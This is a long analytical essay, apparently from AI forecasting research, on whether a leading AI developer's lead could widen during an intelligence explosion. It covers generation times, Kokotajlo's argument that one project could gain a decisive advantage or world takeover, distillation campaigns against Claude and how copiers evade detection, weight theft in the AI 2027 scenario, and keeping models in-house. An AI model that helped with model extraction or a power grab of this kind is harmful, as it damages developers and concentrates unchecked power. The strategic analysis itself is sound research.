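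This result doesn't rule out a software explosion later. Forethought assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the research workforce, which is true only when AI does all the research. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms currently increases research effort by a little over half a percent. Further automation would raise that figure. If it reached 1%, the test would be whether the return to research exceeds 1, which is close to Forethought's question about q. The current estimate of that return is almost exactly 1, so a small error in either direction would change the answer.

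For now, leading developers are probably below the level at which the feedback alone would widen the ratio between them. Public test scores show no sustained widening, which fits this. Progress has been fast mainly because developers keep adding chips and staff. When these inputs grow at the same rate at two companies, a fixed time lead gives a roughly constant ratio.

The feedback could also cross the threshold for only some kinds of work. AI might become very good at improving algorithms whose results are easy to check, such as code that makes a model run faster, while making little progress on research taste or on learning in unfamiliar settings. The gap would then widen first in coding and mathematics, and it might be temporary. If software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, the leader can at most double its efficiency, and the follower can later do the same. Still, Cunningham and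 colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration could open large gaps in capability and power between developers whose technical skill differs only slightly.

### Why a minimum generation time removes the asymptote

The smooth equation assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build another. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and shows that, for an asymptote, it matters more than the size of the improvement.

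He argues that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is always finite. Reaching an asymptote would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time, with gains that add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case in 1985. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they are improving, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years.

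Ord doubts that generation times can fall near zero. A new technology for making chips can take decades, and a better method of pretraining takes months. AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is such a small part of the whole that the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Forethought is more optimistic about training times. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a developer could make its training runs three times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. It could repeat this to keep shortening the runs, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent one.

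Even if Ord is right, the gap can widen. The next table compares the smooth model at r = 1.5 with a stepped version, in which each developer improves its AI once every three months, about the length of a large training run today. Each round of improvement adds an amount proportional to A^1.5. The leader is exactly one round ahead, and both versions start with the same ratio.

| Months from now | Ratio in the smooth model | Ratio with three-month rounds |
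|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | infinite | 3.3 |
| 12 | – | 5.3 |
| 15 | – | 11 |
| 18 | – | 33 |

The leader's advantage still grows faster and faster, but it takes about a year and a half to reach the size it reaches in less than nine months in the smooth model. Followers, governments and the public would have much longer to react.

Ord finds it more plausible that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. Progress then accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and eventually levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

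If research speeds up and then settles at a faster steady pace, the capability gap widens for a while and then levels off. Suppose each generation takes six months and multiplies capability by 3.2, which gives tenfold growth a year. A three-month lead is then half a generation, which makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as the follower on average. If the generation time falls to one month, the same lead is three generations, and the ratio is about 32. The leader reaches the faster pace first, so the ratio grows until the follower reaches that pace too. It then stays near 32 for as long as growth continues at that pace.

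The minimum generation time therefore greatly affects the final gap. If it were two weeks instead of one month, a three-month lead would be six and a half generations, or a factor of about 1,800, unless the leader reached a ceiling first.

### Leads shorter than one generation

In Ord's stepped model, a lead of less than one generation doesn't compound, because the follower catches up before the leader finishes its next generation. If two developers each release a new generation every six months, and the follower is always one month behind, the leader has the better AI for one month in every six. For the other five months, both use equally good AI to build the next generation.

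When the lead is this short, chance can easily change the order. If the follower's next model is slightly better than the leader's, the follower takes the lead until the next release. The frequent changes at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index look much more like this than like a leader steadily pulling away.

A short lead can become more valuable without getting longer if each generation of AI brings a larger improvement than the last. A developer that stays one month ahead might have systems twice as capable as its rivals' in one generation and five times as capable in a later one. Whether that matters depends on what a developer can do with a month of superiority.

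The larger change comes if the generation time falls below the lead. Suppose the leader is one month ahead, and its new model can automate enough research to cut the generation time from six months to one week. By the time the follower gets an equally good model a month later, the leader has completed about four more generations. The leader used to be one generation ahead for one month in every six, but now it stays about four generations ahead, even though the follower is still a month behind.

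Real developers don't have a single generation time, because they can improve a model's scaffolding or fine-tuning while the next large training run is under way. So a leader might benefit somewhat from even a very short lead. But if the gains from these faster methods run out quickly, as Ord expects, the slower work on new models would still determine how far the leader could get.

A two-month lead is a third of a generation if generations take six months, but almost nine generations if they take a week. Outsiders can estimate a developer's time lead from public releases, but they know much less about its generation time. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

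## Does faster progress lengthen or shorten a lead measured in time?

Two developers on the same growth curve stay the same number of months apart, however steep the curve becomes. But real developers have different staff, chips and secrets, and the follower reaches each level later, when more is publicly known, so the lead can change. Faster progress tends to shorten it if the follower shares in the speed-up, and to lengthen it if the leader keeps the speed-up to itself.

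### A rule for the time lead

Let v_L(A) be the leader's speed as it passes capability level A, and v_F(A) the follower's speed when it later passes the same level. The leader needs 1/v_L(A) months to gain one more unit of capability there, and the follower needs 1/v_F(A). The time lead changes by the difference:

change in time lead per unit of capability = 1/v_F(A) − 1/v_L(A)

The lead lengthens only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. For example, if the leader took eight months to get from 160 to 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the follower later takes ten, the lead grows by two months. If the follower takes six, the lead shrinks by two months.

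A leader that is currently improving faster than its rivals may not be gaining any time on them. Its lead in time grows only if it passes each level faster than they later do. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the leader's percentage growth rate reached four times the follower's on the same date, but the lead stayed at three months because the follower later passed every level just as fast.

Help from a developer's own AI depends on how capable that AI is, so leader and follower get the same help at the same level. Help that grows with calendar time, such as better chips, favours the follower because it reaches each level later. In the scenario used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compute quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat an earlier lab's research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

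If the late lab also uses half its compute, it starts with four times the research compute the first lab had. The scenario assumes research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the late lab starts out twice as fast. If the first lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, the late lab takes about 11, and the lead falls from 12 months to 5. This assumes the two labs own equal numbers of chips on any given date.

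### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual transition to advanced AI could give one project a decisive lead. He was replying to people who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors trading with one another and stealing one another's technology. He accepted that picture for the sake of argument and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

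He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and those steamships were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. Kokotajlo concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world during the industrial era. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be equivalent, and he thought leads of that length were reasonably common in technology. (Whether a technical lead really brings that much national power is a separate matter.)

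Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project can lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. A project can use every public idea plus its own hoard, but not anyone else's. The project with the largest hoard therefore leads, even if the others together have discovered far more.

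Suppose there are 20 projects. The leader finds 12 ideas a year and each of the others finds 10. The leader makes only 6% of all discoveries, but it gains two ideas a year on every rival as long as all the projects keep their ideas to themselves. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the gap grows even faster.

Kokotajlo also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because spies and employees would still be human and work in human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

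### Why shared progress shortens the lead

The model measures the lead in ideas. When everyone finds ideas faster, a lead of the same number of ideas is shorter in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in house and gets the other 90% from public research. He compares this to two cars on a motorway ramp, pushed by a strong wind that provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

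Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so the lead is 36 months. Public research then speeds up and gives each of them 90 ideas a year, while the leader finds another 10 a year and keeps them secret. After a year, the leader is 40 ideas ahead, but the follower now needs only about five months to gain 40 ideas. The lead has shrunk by about 31 months, even though the leader has kept all its secrets and added to them.

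Almost all of that loss occurs because the follower moves quickly through levels the leader had already passed. At the new pace, it gains the 30 ideas that originally separated them in four months. Beyond those levels, the lead slowly grows again, because the leader gains 100 ideas a year and the follower gains 90. The lead is 5.3 months after one year and 6.7 months after two. A jump in the pace therefore shortens the lead once, and a leader with a steady private advantage can rebuild it if the pace then stops rising.

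In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising. Suppose each developer's stock of ideas doubles at a regular interval, the leader keeps a share h of its new ideas secret, and the follower gets only the public ones. The follower's stock then approaches 1 − h times the leader's, and the lead approaches the time the follower needs to make up that ratio:

time lead = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − h))

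| Share of new ideas the leader finds and keeps secret | Time lead if ideas double every year | Time lead if ideas double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 5 days |
| 30% | 6.2 months | 16 days |
| 50% | 12 months | 1 month |

Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead, and that, all else equal, this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

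The correction weakens as developers publish less of their research. In the worked example, suppose publication stops after the first year and the follower goes back to finding 10 ideas a year on its own. Its 40-idea deficit then amounts to 48 months, more than the original lead. This is plausible, and in Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that labs already keep some research private and release their models with a lag.

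Kokotajlo's correction implies that followers' lags should have fallen after the frontier sped up in April 2024 if most progress was public. The measured Chinese and open-weight lags given earlier don't clearly show this fall. This is only weak evidence against the correction, because followers' access to chips and the number of companies publishing their methods changed over the same period.

### Does copying speed up when research does?

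Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower country that advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

If the leader moves at a constant speed v, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Both countries are then moving at speed v, so the time lead is (1 − a/v)/δ months. In Gan's illustrative scenario, δ is 10.6% and the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace, which gives a time lead of about eight months.

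The next table uses them to compare what happens when everyone's research becomes ten times faster.

| Case | Time lead | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 8 months | 1 |
| Research ten times faster, same diffusion rate | 8 months | 10 |
| Research and diffusion both ten times faster | 25 days | 1 |

Faster research alone leaves the time lead unchanged and multiplies the capability gap. The time lead shrinks only if knowledge also spreads faster.

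Tom Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how faster progress would affect a lead measured in time, in the discussion of Davidson's 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that people leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If one country's research ran 100 times faster, its rivals would still need about as long as before to copy a new product, and by then the product would be obsolete. Davidson asked why copying should speed up any less than invention, since the copiers would have AI too and would start with more clues.

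Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's relied on human engineers, and he agreed that copying might become almost 100 times faster if the follower's AI were about as good as the leader's. Davidson estimated that, in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead could amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He accepted that a follower so far behind might copy too slowly to catch up before the explosion ended.

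If this is right, the length of the initial lead matters a great deal. A follower a few weeks behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's and can copy almost as fast as the leader invents, so the lead stays short. But a follower six months behind may copy much more slowly, which helps keep it behind. Today's leading American companies look more like the first case, and the best Chinese companies might be closer to the second.

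A lead can also be longer than published lags suggest, since these measure only how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In Gan's scenario, the published lag would be six months, but the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped completely. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last part mostly through its own slower research. Gan derives the 81% from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

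### Can a company afford to keep its ideas to itself?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post, Paul Christiano objected that a company that hoards its best technology gives up the money customers would pay to use it, which could fund further progress. An AI project also has to buy chips, energy, data and other companies' private technology. Christiano expected that once AI became really valuable, projects that traded would progress radically faster than projects that used their inventions only in house.

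The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rough idea of how much ground a lab could lose by no longer serving customers. The lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Moving the customers' share into research would give it 1.9 times as much research compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast. But suppose the lost sales meant that it could buy no more chips, while an equally large rival kept doubling its stock every six months. The rival would have as much research compute in less than six months, and its advantage would grow from then on.

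Kokotajlo replied that investors can be patient. As of 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leading project could survive on outside money for about five years. He conceded part of Christiano's point. In a very fast-growing economy, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor, relative to everyone else, to fund it three years later. A government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy and spending the revenue on a secret project, whose budget would grow along with the economy.

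So far, investors have put in more money than either side of that exchange suggested. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford's AI Index. That figure covers the whole industry, but it is nearly 300 times the annual loss that Kokotajlo mentioned. Chan and colleagues say that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Governments paid for both, so a government could plausibly fund a developer on this scale. But Christiano's objection becomes stronger as the sums grow, because fewer investors could support a company at this level without income from sales.

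Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out in the same discussion that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. His *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* develops the idea and describes a developer that funds its research by selling AI services while keeping the underlying technology secret. He thought a developer could sustain this in a gradual takeoff, but probably couldn't rely on investors alone.

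Wei Dai's model fits today's leading developers best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models but keep the parameters secret, so the choice Christiano describes between income and secrecy is less stark than it looked in 2019. Money may not be their tightest constraint. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) suggests that a frontier lab sells less access to its models than customers would buy, because it values the chips more for research than for the revenue they would earn.

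Selling products can even lengthen a developer's lead in time. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a simulation study by the American research organisation RAND, finds that the gap between competitors can grow even if AI never improves AI. Customers' use of a product generates data to learn from, and the income pays for infrastructure that rivals can't match. A follower with less of both would take longer than the leader did to pass each level of capability. In other runs, the spread of technology or the difficulty of adding capital quickly was enough to make the competitors converge again.

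But if anyone can buy a service, rivals can study it and perhaps use it in their own research. Kokotajlo replied in the 2025 discussion that the leader would sell its second-best AI and keep the best in house. Companies can already do this for a while by deploying models internally. How long they can continue depends on how far ahead they are. If a company is two months ahead, rivals will be selling something as good as its secret model about two months after it finishes that model. By then it has to release the model or a better one, or lose customers to them.

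## How could followers copy what the leader has built?

A follower can learn from what the leader sells or publishes, hire the leader's staff, or steal its work. If these routes stay open and speed up along with research, followers could stay close during an intelligence explosion. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | What the follower gets | How long it takes today | Does it speed up when research does? |
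|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and open weights | Methods, or a complete but older model | Hours to download, months until someone publishes | Only if developers keep publishing |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Know-how, including what failed | Weeks to months | Hardly |
| Distillation | Many of the skills of a released model | Days to weeks to collect answers, then training | Partly, if the leader keeps selling access |
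| Using the leader's model for research | Skilled labour | Available from the day of release | Yes, if the leader sells its best model |
| Theft | The weights, or the methods behind them | Hours to copy, perhaps years to prepare | Partly, since AI helps both attackers and defenders |

### Published work and former employees

When a paper describes a method, a follower still has to reproduce it. When a model's weights are open, the follower can download the finished model and train it further. But the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models, so they mostly help developers who are further behind than that.

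A follower with fewer chips may also gain less than the leader from the same published method, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at one scale, and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. These experiments were tiny next to modern training runs, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

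Employees know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. They can take this knowledge to a rival or start their own company, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) notes that non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from competing with a former employer, make such start-ups harder. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce these clauses.

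As Kokotajlo argued, people would still pass on secrets at human speed. If research ran ten times faster, an employee who took three months to change jobs would arrive with knowledge as outdated as 30-month-old knowledge is today. As AI did more of the leader's work, people would also understand less of it, and a follower can't hire the leader's AI. Still, someone who knows why a training method works might be able to explain it in an afternoon.

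### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The follower can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, or use the stronger model to grade answers from its own model during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half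 its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Later campaigns were larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 640,000 a day.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations against six Chinese companies. It says distillation was the core of their development strategy and significantly shortened development times and cut costs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 dates from April, so Z.ai was copying a model that was at most a few months old.

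But it's hard to tell how much distillation has helped. The accusations come from competitors and the American government, and they don't compare models trained with and without the copied answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, though it may have collected far more from other companies' models.

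*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back China and says that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The two sides disagree about permission, which doesn't affect how well distillation works.

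Distillation can work very well. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But Epoch AI also points out that distillation only makes it cheaper to reach a level that a larger model has already reached. A follower that relied on distillation alone could shorten its lag but couldn't overtake the leader. It might do a little better by copying several leaders at once, and the American agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model.

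The leader can also make copying harder. The agencies' suggestions include showing less of the model's reasoning, varying its answers and secretly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model (Help Net Security). Followers respond by spreading their requests over many accounts and checking the answers for signs of tampering. Copying at this scale also takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

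### How quickly does catching up get cheaper?

Once one developer has reached a level of capability, others can usually reach it with less compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the required compute falls. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

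Other estimates of software progress are lower. A widely cited one is 3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50. The estimates differ partly because the 3-fold figure uses data from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training.

A more important reason is that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. MIRI's estimate describes developers who already know that a level of capability is reachable, may know some of the methods, and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it (distillation). Distillation also makes followers look more efficient than they are, because the usual count of a model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher model.

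The next table shows what these rates would mean for a developer with a tenth of the compute that the first model needed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI's result is very uncertain. At individual capability levels, the yearly fall ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both, which barely changed the estimates (to 16-fold and 44-fold), and the critic accepted this.

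Other objections are stronger. Developers may have trained later models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute misses. Overall, MIRI expected the training compute needed to catch up to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast for one example works out at about 13-fold, so both expected a much faster fall than 3-fold a year.

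These figures come from a period when leaders regularly released their best models, so they don't measure how fast followers could catch up with a model they had never been able to use.

### Could a follower use the leader's model to overtake it?

Parker Whitfill, who has estimated the pace of algorithmic progress, argues that an intelligence explosion might favour a fast follower. Suppose the leader's sixth-generation model builds the seventh, and the seventh builds the eighth. If the leader then sells access to the eighth, a rival could use it to build a ninth. The rival would then have the best model without paying for the research behind the seventh and eighth.

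In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. The rival can instead use the leader's model to help develop new AI. The central assumption of an intelligence explosion is that AI can help build AI better than itself. If it can do this for the leader, it can in principle do the same for a paying customer.

Access to the leader's model also weakens the main reason to expect a lead to grow. The leader's research is faster because its AI is better, but a rival that rents the same AI gets much of the same help. Suppose the leader took six months to build its eighth-generation model using its seventh. A follower with its own seventh-generation model rents the leader's eighth, which makes research twice as fast as the seventh would. The follower then builds its own eighth-generation model in three months, which cuts its time lag by three months.

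The rival would still find it difficult to overtake the leader. It needs its own training code, data and chips. The leader has probably been using the eighth-generation model since before its release and doesn't pay the retail price. So unless the rival has some other advantage, such as better researchers, Whitfill's argument gives more reason to expect a narrower gap than a change of leader.

Whitfill also asks whether a leader could stop rivals from using its model this way. The leader can forbid the practice in its terms of use, but a rival's engineer asking for help with code looks much like any other customer. Limiting how much each customer can buy might work better. If an AI researcher needs 1,000 exchanges to do a day's work, the traffic Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be enough for about 640 AI researchers. That many would be useful today, but a frontier developer might eventually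 run millions on its own chips.

### Keeping the best model in-house

The leader can avoid most of this if it keeps its best model in-house and sells the second-best, as Kokotajlo suggested. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why developers may increasingly do so. A model that can replace scarce AI researchers may be worth more to the company than customers would pay for it, and keeping it in-house stops rivals from using it.

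Developers have already held models back for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee says the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence plans a single product and intends to go straight to superintelligence. Stix and colleagues think the company will probably keep all its earlier systems to itself.

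A delay like this sets a minimum on how long copying through public access takes. If the leader keeps a model internal for six months and a follower needs two months to learn from it after release, the copy arrives eight months after the original. The follower can close the gap sooner only by doing its own research, stealing from the leader or hiring the leader's former employees.

A leader that keeps a model internal gets less outside testing, in addition to giving up revenue and customer data. Stix and colleagues point out that released models usually go through several rounds of testing and encounter many kinds of users. A company may find the flaws in an internal model only after something goes wrong. If that model is helping to build its successor, a hidden flaw could spoil months of research or be passed on to the successor.

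Restricted releases, such as those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, are a compromise. OpenAI similarly restricts access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. The restrictions are mainly meant to prevent misuse, but they also make the models harder to copy.

Restricting access to a model may not be enough to protect its capabilities. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that the Alibaba campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. If Alibaba was using Anthropic's public models, Anthropic apparently believes that copying them also helps a follower get closer to the capabilities of a restricted one. However, Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger, and its claim is a prediction.

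### Theft and the AI 2027 scenario

A model can be stolen even if the company never releases it. A thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's capabilities at once and can run it on any suitable chips. Stix and colleagues consider attackers such as foreign governments, competitors, terrorist groups and disloyal employees.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, theft helps China stay close to the United States in AI. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has far more chips than its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, a model that speeds up AI research considerably. The theft briefly brings DeepCent almost level with OpenBrain. OpenBrain then tightens its security and moves ahead again with better models, but DeepCent stays within months of it.

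The theft moves DeepCent forward only once, and after that it has to rely on its own research speed. Suppose a thief starts level with the leader but does research half as fast. After six months, it has reached the level the leader had after three, so it is three months behind and the lag is still growing. To stay close for longer, it would have to steal again. The size of the gap depends heavily on when the theft happens and how soon the leader improves its security. Both are assumptions in the scenario, so it illustrates how theft could keep a follower close but isn't evidence that it would.

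Stolen methods can be useful for longer than stolen weights, because a follower can also apply them to its next model. They may also be easier to smuggle out, since a description of a training method can fit in a short document. AI could help thieves find weaknesses in the leader's security and help the leader fix them. But if internal AI systems work directly on the company's code, as Stix and colleagues expect, thieves may target those systems to get the code.

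### Do followers have more reason to innovate?

Copying keeps a follower close to the leader only if the follower also keeps investing. Economists disagree about whether leaders or challengers have the stronger motive to invest. A leader that launches a better product loses some sales of its existing one, while a challenger can take sales from others. But the leader also has a reason to innovate first, to keep challengers out.

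*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that hard disk drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for technological opportunities, financial constraints and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker when firms made drives for their own use and when many new firms were entering the market.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), the published version of the 2011 paper, studies the same industry from 1981 to 1998. Established firms could innovate more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to act first, but their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57% of the difference in innovation between the two groups. The study is less relevant to AI companies that are close rivals, because it compares established firms with newcomers.

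The disk drive results may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Leading AI companies already replace their own best models every few months, so fear of losing sales doesn't seem to hold them back much. Once AI does most research, the leader would value a better model mainly for speeding up the next round of research. The leader would then resemble the firms that made drives for their own use, among which Lerner found a weaker effect.

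A follower might also give up if it fell too far behind. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models firms that build up knowledge during a race, and finds that the trailing firm tries to catch up under some conditions. Challengers may do best when the technology changes. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models an industry where small firms sell their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation of technology, but leadership persists in mature generations. Data from the disk drive industry give this model some support.

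### When would copying slow down?

The most worrying case is that the leader speeds up while followers lose their ways of copying it. This could easily happen, because automated research would give the leader reasons to act in ways that make copying harder. Its best model would be worth more in-house, so it would have less reason to sell access. It could also let fewer people see its methods, so departing staff would have less to take with them. And it would probably spend more on security, since a theft would do it more harm.

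Suppose a leader now releases each model a month after building it, and followers take another four months to copy it, so the copy arrives five months after the original. The leader's research then becomes ten times faster. If copying also became ten times faster and the leader still released models after a month, a copy would arrive after about six weeks. In that time, the leader would make 14 months of progress at today's pace. If the leader instead held each model back for six months and copying only became twice as fast, the copy would arrive after eight months, and the leader would make 80 months of progress at today's pace.

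Copying would also slow down if the follower's own AI were too weak to make good use of what it obtained, as in Davidson's case of a follower six months behind. The follower might steal a training method that it couldn't adapt to its own chips, or collect millions of answers and take months to work out which ones were useful.

But a single company can't close all the routes. If the leader releases nothing, but the second-best developer is only a few weeks behind and keeps selling its best model, followers can copy that one and stay close to the best model anyone has released. Withholding its models would let the leader pull away from followers only if the other frontier companies withheld theirs too, or fell so far behind that copying their models was of little use.

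## Can more computing power outweigh a head start?

A follower with more chips can overtake a leader that started three months earlier, but in an intelligence explosion the follower has to start using those chips early. The value of the leader's better software depends on whether AI researchers can make progress without running many more experiments, and the published estimates of whether they can contradict each other.

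### What the chips are for

When AI does the research, a developer needs compute to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments (such as training small models to compare two methods), and to train the successor model. It usually needs compute to serve customers as well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and development.

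Developers probably use most of the research half of their compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They found no public data on how much compute developers use to run AI researchers.

The growth equation used earlier treats chips only as a way to run more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same simplification and leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to future work.

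A shortage of training compute could hold back even a developer with excellent algorithms. Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, as with the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A developer with training compute of T = 10 cannot exceed a capability of 100, however good its algorithms become. With T = 20, the limit is 400. In this model, a follower with twice the leader's training compute could therefore end up four times as capable. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit a fixed stock.

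### How much compute offsets a three-month lead?

Suppose AI does all the research, and the follower has c times the leader's compute and divides it the same way. The follower then progresses c^λ times as fast as the leader did at the same capability, where λ is the crowding exponent. The examples here assume λ = 0.75, though nobody has measured it. At that value, a follower with twice the leader's compute does research about 1.7 times as fast.

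In the earlier example with r = 1.5, a follower that is T months from the asymptote trails a leader that is T − 3 months from it. The leader's percentage growth rate is T/(T − 3) times the follower's. To stop the ratio between them from growing, the follower has to be faster by that factor at any given capability:

c^0.75 = T/(T − 3)

| Follower's months to the asymptote at equal compute | Compute needed to offset the lead | Result with twice the leader's compute |
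|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 times the leader's | Follower overtakes after 4.4 months |
| 12 | 1.5 times | Follower overtakes after 4.4 months |
| 6 | 2.5 times | Leader reaches the asymptote first, after 3 months |
| 4 | 6.3 times | Leader reaches the asymptote first, after 1 month |

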